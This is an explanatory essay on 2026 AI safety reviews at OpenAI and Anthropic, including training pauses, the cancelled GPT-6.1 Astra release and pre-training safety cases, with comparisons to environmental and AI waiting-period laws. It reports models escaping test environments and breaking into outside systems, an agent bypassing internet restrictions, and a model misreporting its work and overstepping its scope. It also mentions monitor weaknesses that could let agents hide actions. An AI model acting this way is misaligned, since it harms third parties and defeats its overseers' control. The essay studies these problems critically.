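The formula also assumes that the harm stops when the company withdraws the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, so r has no limit. OpenAI says that a developer who shares weights should consider how a malicious person could modify the model, including by training it further. Even without the weights, someone who gets usable instructions for a weapon on the first day still has them after the withdrawal. Restoring an older chatbot also doesn't undo what users did on the new one's advice.

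Critics of iterative deployment mostly worry about much larger harms. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues that developers of a system that might kill everyone should wait until they know how to prevent that. OpenAI expects to learn enough from weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive. The disagreement is largely about whether failures in weaker systems will resemble those in stronger ones, and OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

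Most of the useful learning about a dam has to happen before construction, because the builders can't quickly restore the river, even though people may notice the effects as soon as the reservoir fills. The same is true of publishing a model's weights, which a company can't quickly undo. But if a company can limit a model's first users, watch them closely and withdraw the model before anyone does serious harm, it can reasonably leave part of the review until after the launch.

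## Training pauses and a cancelled release at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, only helps with a model that customers are already using. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A safety check before launch would not have applied to the model mainly responsible, which was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

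Over the next few months, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a planned release because of safety concerns, and Anthropic paused some of its work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Found that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week training pause and said its largest planned run was on hold |
| 28 August | Started the large run again |
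| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an incident, and later paused all training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and proposed safety documentation before further training |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Published an account of its safety reviews |

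### Two pauses in training

In the August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause was already over when the company announced it, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Staff had used the time to isolate the research systems better, attack them to find weaknesses and monitor more of what the models did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the higher standards caused significant costs and delays to research.

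OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the finding about Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. Part of the August response therefore followed from an existing rule. This helps safety staff, because a tester who finds an ability at that level doesn't have to persuade managers from scratch to act on it.

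The largest RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It was probably meant for a later model than GPT-6 Astra, although AFP described it as the run that would produce Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after the restart, which is hardly enough time to finish and test the biggest run the company had ever planned.

The August measures also seem to have interrupted safety research. OpenAI kept many research jobs suspended until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some of this work had stopped too. Researchers have to run a model to study its behavior, so suspending jobs can stop their work, whereas a biologist can keep counting birds while a permit is on hold.

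The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether to stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had said in August that teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, and staff seem to have taken about five times that long.

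The authority to stop a run is less useful if staff aren't sure when to use it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system OpenAI introduced in November that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. The 11 days are counted from the incident, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter.

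During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which staff fixed before training resumed. The company announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had disclosed weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

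### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and to Codex, its programming tool, in October. It cancelled the launch during the second training pause, but for a separate reason. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, pressing on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes the Journal's account at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Free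 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the Wall Street Journal didn't name the tests. Without names or scores, it is hard to tell how much worse the model was.

One improvement was that the model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off between avoiding this "laziness" and staying within scope. Some customers would probably have liked the more persistent model, much as many users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

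OpenAI's own researchers raised the objection during internal testing. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, doesn't name them. It is also unclear who made the final decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees the result. That committee can delay a release until the model meets its safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But the framework mainly covers dangerous abilities such as hacking, whereas deception and overstepping are failures of behaviour, so OpenAI may have made the decision through another process.

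The length of the review is also unknown. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra 25 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, but staff may have started testing GPT-6.1 Astra before that release began, because work on successive models overlaps.

The decision matches what OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode, when it said that bad behaviour by a model could block a launch. But it is a fairly easy test of that promise. In April 2025 the results were good and testers had only their unease as a reason for concern. In September 2026 the results themselves had got worse, so managers didn't have to rely on anyone's impression.

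Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, since an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem. The oil companies in Alaska had a similar reason to listen to Lachenbruch. We can't tell in either case how much weight the specialists' advice would have carried if it had gone against the builder's interests.

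OpenAI doesn't cancel every model that is worse than its predecessor in some respect. It released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than the previous model's. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged this in early September, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

OpenAI hoped to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched 50 days after the cancellation, may be one of those versions. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have had a new Astra model 17 to 47 days earlier.

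That delay was real but hardly shows in the release dates. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was two days shorter than the gap before GPT-5.6. The August pause is even less visible, because the gap before GPT-6 Astra equaled OpenAI's median, though it might have been shorter without the pause.

Outsiders can learn less about the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, than about the models that passed review. For 7 October to 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra but no report on Astra. Federal statistics on impact statements have a similar gap for withdrawn projects.

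### Safety documentation before training

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a much earlier check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risks that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

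The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how the company runs training, and the investigation of incidents. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they provide for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people explain in advance how a project might fail. They also call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If all three have to agree, the head of safety can hold up a training run, a power that no environmental planner at New Melones had over the dam.

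Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. This seems sensible, because the research lead and the chief scientist presumably have research results to deliver, much as Forest Service line officers have timber targets.

OpenAI quickly put at least part of the proposal into practice. Raj reports that by mid-November, researchers had to link every job that ran AI agents to an approved safety case. The quality of the cases can't be judged from this rule, but OpenAI describes them as an aspiration, which suggests that the early ones fall short of those in aviation.

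OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that went wrong on 20 September. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote afterwards. That assumption was wrong, but having it in writing helped because other runs presumably relied on the same restrictions, which gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop them too.

### How reviews at each stage bring staff in earlier

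OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and then the company releases it. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says that its new requirements, including safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, "slow the pace of model releases".

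Suppose a company starts training a model on day 0, gives it to employees on day 60 and launches it on day 90. If safety staff first see the model on day 76, they have two weeks to review the launch, but they are 16 days too late to influence the decision to use the model internally and 76 days too late to influence how training begins. If the company requires a review before each step, staff have to see the training plan before day 0 and the model before day 60. By the launch, they have a month of evidence from internal use. OpenAI reviews the monitoring alerts from internal use before it releases a model, according to 日本時事新聞.

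The internal stage deserves its own review because the model gets much wider access. At OpenAI, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI considers this access a major change in risk and tests the model's behaviour before allowing it.

At the earliest review there is no finished model to test, so staff have to judge the plan, including which tasks the model will train on, how the company will score the model's answers and how it will contain the model. These are also the easiest things to change at that point. The wildlife officials at New Melones also benefited from speaking up early.

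More reviews may not mean more hours of review work on each model, because if the same small team has to check three stages instead of one, each check may become shorter. OpenAI says it slows releases to meet its standards, which should help if the company also has enough people to do the reviews.

### Anthropic's pauses and its dropped pledge

In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations reduced the immediate danger, but Anthropic presumably went without their results in the meantime.

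By then, Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three early policies, describes when developers would halt development because their safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its earlier pledge, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

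The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. In August, however, Altman thought the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

The August pauses show that Anthropic can still stop some of its work without the pledge. But a safety researcher who wants a full pause can no longer cite that commitment, and her managers can now reply that a competitor is close behind.

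Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the problem of competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September. He called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else.

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own largest models until the end of the year. He thought it was in a position to do so because its Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead of its rivals. He didn't want Anthropic to announce a commitment, because of legal concerns about competitors agreeing to slow down. One of his exceptions was if OpenAI released its next Astra or Sol upgrade. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the cancellation,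 so that exception applied. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic pledged to give the embedded evaluators the same access as employees. This could solve several problems that outside testers had with earlier models, such as short notice and brief access. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz examines these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether training gave the company's models an incentive to work secretly against their developers, and whether its monitoring would catch them if they did. The team will have access to unreleased models, training data and behaviour flagged by the monitors,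 which is closer to the deep access that METR thought such questions required.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

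Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get the resources each assessment needs, not an employee's general access. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House accord and didn't mention the September pledge. Still, four months is much longer than any outside evaluator is known to have had with the models covered earlier, and the team doesn't have to finish before a particular launch.

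### Staff influence or outside pressure

Outside events are the simplest explanation for the August pause. OpenAI named the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason, and it could not easily treat an attack on another business as an internal matter. More than 1,000 tech employees had also signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Staff probably contributed through the finding about Astra, which came from inside OpenAI and triggered the stricter rules for Critical models.

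The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of staff influence. The researchers found the problem before the public had used the model, and the company cancelled a planned launch because of it. But September was an unusually bad month to release a model that exceeded its instructions. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It announced the cancellation the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, and at about the same time Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT.

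OpenAI also faced pressure to release models. Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called fears about AI a "hoax". Because Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI could lose customers if it held back a model. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to have simply forced the decision, although the publicity must have made the researchers' warning harder to ignore.

Not everyone who worked on safety at OpenAI thought they had gained influence. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned shortly before or after the cancellation. In an Atlantic essay of 3 October, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

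OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including by passing some to an outside review group without following proper procedure. They replied that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrible for the staff who remained. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in Financial Express, reports that the company denies dismissing them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the evidence, but even a justified dismissal could make other staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

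In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central preparedness team, which had run the rushed GPT-4o tests. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. This arrangement may give the head of safety more say, or it may leave fewer people whose only job is to look for catastrophic risks.

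Internal influence and outside pressure probably worked together, as they did in the Army Corps of Engineers. After the Hugging Face incident in July, a safety researcher at OpenAI who warned that a model might escape its test environment could cite a real example instead of only describing a possibility.

If her argument depends on a recent incident, it may lose force as people forget the incident. A release cancelled in a month without such an incident would be stronger evidence that staff can stop a launch on their own. The new reviews and approvals could help staff keep some of their influence until then, but OpenAI set these rules itself and can relax them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

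## Waiting periods in environmental law and in AI law

A company can't relax a waiting period that the law imposes. For decades, US environmental rules required an agency that had finished a study to wait before acting on it.

### The minimum periods for an impact statement

The Council on Environmental Quality's rules set three minimum periods for an EIS. Agencies generally had to give the public at least 45 days to comment on the draft. They could not make a decision until 90 days after the notice of the draft or 30 days after the notice of the final EIS, whichever came later. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Timing of agency action* counts the 90-day and 30-day periods from the day the Environmental Protection Agency announced the document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

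If the notice of the draft appeared on day a and the notice of the final EIS on day b, the earliest day for a decision was the later of a + 90 and b + 30. An agency that published its final EIS 45 days after the draft had to wait another 45 days, while one that took 200 days had to wait only 30. The 90-day rule mattered only when the final EIS came less than 60 days after the draft. Most statements took much longer than that, so the 30-day rule usually set the earliest decision date.

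An officer who wanted to sign immediately couldn't, so his staff didn't have to persuade him to wait. A biologist could show him a critical letter about the final EIS without asking him to postpone signing.

Other agencies could also use the time. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's procedure for "predecision referrals", an agency that thought another agency's plan would have unacceptable environmental effects could ask the Council to review it. The agency had 25 days from the final EIS to make the referral, so the 30-day wait kept the lead agency from signing its decision first. Opponents could also prepare a lawsuit before construction began. Judge Hart's 14 days' notice in the Alaska pipeline case served the same purpose.

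The 30-day wait did not require anyone to change the decision, and it came at the end of a three-year study, which is late to propose a different alternative. Agencies typically took 2.8 months over this step, so the minimum mainly restrained those that wanted to move faster. Some of those were exempt, because in the later wording of the rule on FindLaw, the wait did not apply where a statute let an agency combine the final EIS with the record of decision.

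### What remains after the withdrawal

The Council on Environmental Quality's rules rested on an order that President Carter issued in 1977. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Council concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies without it. The Council gave the public 30 days to comment on removing the rules, and the removal took effect 15 days after the comment period ended. Some commenters wanted at least 90 more days and thought the 15-day gap made their comments meaningless. The Council replied that it hadn't been obliged to ask for comments at all. It received about 108,000 submissions, mostly form letters, and made the removal final in January 2026 without changes.

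Congress had set NEPA's maximum time limits in the statute but left the minimum periods to the Council. Removing the rules therefore ended the government-wide minimum waiting periods but left the deadlines in place.

Some agencies still have their own waiting periods. A July 2026 copy of eCFR's *Timing of Commission action* includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's minimum wait. The Postal Service had the 90-day and 30-day periods in May 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Time frames for environmental impact statement actions*. The highway safety agency's procedures, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timing of proposed NHTSA actions*, included both periods, but the agency rescinded those procedures in July 2025. Interior, Energy, Agriculture and the Army Corps of Engineers replaced or revised their procedures at about the same time. Supporters of the change argued that agencies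 could now fit the process to their own work. The change also means that whether a wait is guaranteed depends on which agency is in charge.

### What AI laws require before a release

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States specify when a developer must produce a document, but they don't require the developer to wait afterwards.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once a general-purpose model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. The threshold depends mainly on the computing power used in training, so the notice can come months before release. It gives regulators a warning but no power to delay the release until they have studied the model.

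The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds a safety report. A developer must complete the report "before placing a model on the market" and give it to the EU's AI Office by then. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may receive the full report three weeks after customers receive the model. The 20 business days that the code provides for outside evaluators are closer to a minimum period, but that time is for testing, and the code doesn't require any further wait after the results arrive.

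California's SB 53 requires a public report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model", so a company can publish on launch day, as OpenAI did with its system cards for Astra and GPT-6.2. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow the California law closely, and the revised act doesn't require a waiting period either.

Illinois's SB 315 is the third of these state laws. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the legislators behind all three ask AI companies to agree among themselves to pace development until safety research catches up. They presumably didn't think their own laws would pace development in this way.

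China comes closest to a real waiting period. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators expect a company to complete the filing before it opens the service to the public. The measures don't specify a number of days; the wait lasts as long as the regulator takes. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a long wait doesn't necessarily mean more testing for the dangers that worry METR or SecureBio.

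The table also includes an American executive order and two bills.

| Law or proposal | What the developer provides | When | Who receives it | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | safety report | "before placing a model on the market"; the full version can be 15 business days late | EU AI Office | no |
| California SB 53 | transparency report | "before, or concurrently with, deploying" | the public | no |
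| New York RAISE Act | similar report | by deployment | the public | no |
| China's generative AI measures | security assessment and filing | before public launch, in practice | internet regulator | yes, for no fixed time |
| US executive order, June 2026 | access to the model | "up to 30 days before" release to trusted partners | federal government | no, voluntary |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | access, including weights | "not later than 21 calendar days before" release | National Security Agency | yes, 21 days |
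| American AI Security Act (bill) | access and safety information | before release or after substantial changes | National Security Agency | yes, normally up to 30 days, or 60 if extended |

### The federal order, the accord and the bills

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could decline to take part, or could give the government only one day, since the 30 days are a maximum. The order also bars its use to create a mandatory licence. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

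Newsday says the government's month comes before a model's public release. In the order, it comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", who get it ahead of everyone else, so the public might wait longer. How this works in practice is unclear because the framework is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the framework.

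The White House accord that Trump and six companies signed later that month doesn't set a waiting period. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. A company could apparently launch a model first and let the evaluator examine its controls afterwards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't a law and doesn't specify a common testing method.

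Two bills pending in late 2026 would set a waiting period for AI model releases. U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the first, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, in July. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA could offer security guidance but couldn't forbid the release.

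The minimum fine for breaking the rule would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could probably afford. Before imposing a fine, the government would have to give the developer seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A developer could therefore launch early, wait for the notice and then withdraw the model without paying anything. Withdrawing the model would do little if the developer had already published the weights.

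Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the bill's 30-day NSA review, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This review is a stronger check than the NEPA waiting period, after which an agency could still reject every comment. It is also a less certain one, because an understaffed NSA could miss the deadline and lose its power to require changes.

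A 2024 Senate bill, which never became law, would have given a new federal office 90 days to review a model, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*.

Other proposals would set conditions for release but not a number of days. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. A halt would require evidence of danger, whereas a waiting period applies before anyone has found a problem.

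The two bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them. Democrats won both houses in November, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, though it says divided government makes the outcome uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Would a fixed interval help?

The main argument for a fixed interval is that staff wouldn't have to ask for more time, as GPT-4o's testers would have had to. If the law required a month between the safety report and the launch, a tester could spend that month following up an unclear result, and her managers couldn't blame her for the delay.

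Outside evaluators would also gain some bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that changing the balance of power would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

A public report would also let critics check the company's reasoning while the release decision was still open. If OpenAI had been required to publish the GPT-6.2 system card 30 days before the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of it could have appeared 26 days before customers got the model instead of four days after. Both bills would instead send the model and the accompanying information to the NSA. Warner's bill would let some independent experts test models before release, but it would allow limits on what they could publish. A waiting period without a public report could still help government testers, but it wouldn't give company staff any public criticism to cite.

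A wait of 21 or 30 days would give evaluators far more time than the four business days that SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. One objection is that a few weeks are still too short for testing, and human trials and new kinds of test can take longer. Warner's 21 days contain only 15 business days, fewer than the 20 in the evaluators' AEF-1 standard, while 30 days contain about 21 business days.

NEPA's 30 days and the 30 days in the AI proposals also cover different work. Under NEPA, the 30 days began after the agency had finished its study, so people needed only to read it and respond. In the AI proposals, the period begins when the government gets the model, so the testing has to be done within the 30 days. Two separate periods would make more sense, one for evaluators to test the model and a shorter one for people to read the results.

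Opponents also worry that rivals who don't wait will get ahead. Trump postponed signing the June order because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushing to regulate AI would mean losing "the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

How much a waiting period harms a developer depends on who is exempt. If every developer has to wait 30 days, each launch comes 30 days later, but the gaps between launches need not grow because companies can work on the next model in the meantime. If a rival is exempt, a 30-day wait is a serious disadvantage, because the leading model typically stays ahead for about seven weeks. Chinese companies also face some waits because of a filing process at home. But that process covers public services in China, and an American law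 would have difficulty stopping people from downloading a Chinese model's weights.

A waiting period could also delay safety fixes like OpenAI's quick correction of GPT-4o's flattery. The Gottheimer bill would require a new review after "substantial modifications", which could include retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault. Waiting can also harm defenders, since a hospital can use a model that finds security flaws to help repair its systems. The June order partly deals with this by giving trusted partners early access.

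The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can skip environmental law's 30-day wait when it makes a rule to protect public health or safety, according to FindLaw's *Timing of Commission action*. An AI law could similarly let developers immediately restore an earlier version of a model or restrict its abilities. The law would have to define this exception narrowly, because almost any new model is safer than the last one in some respect. For example, OpenAI could have called the launch of GPT-5 a safety fix because the model flattered people less than GPT-4o did.
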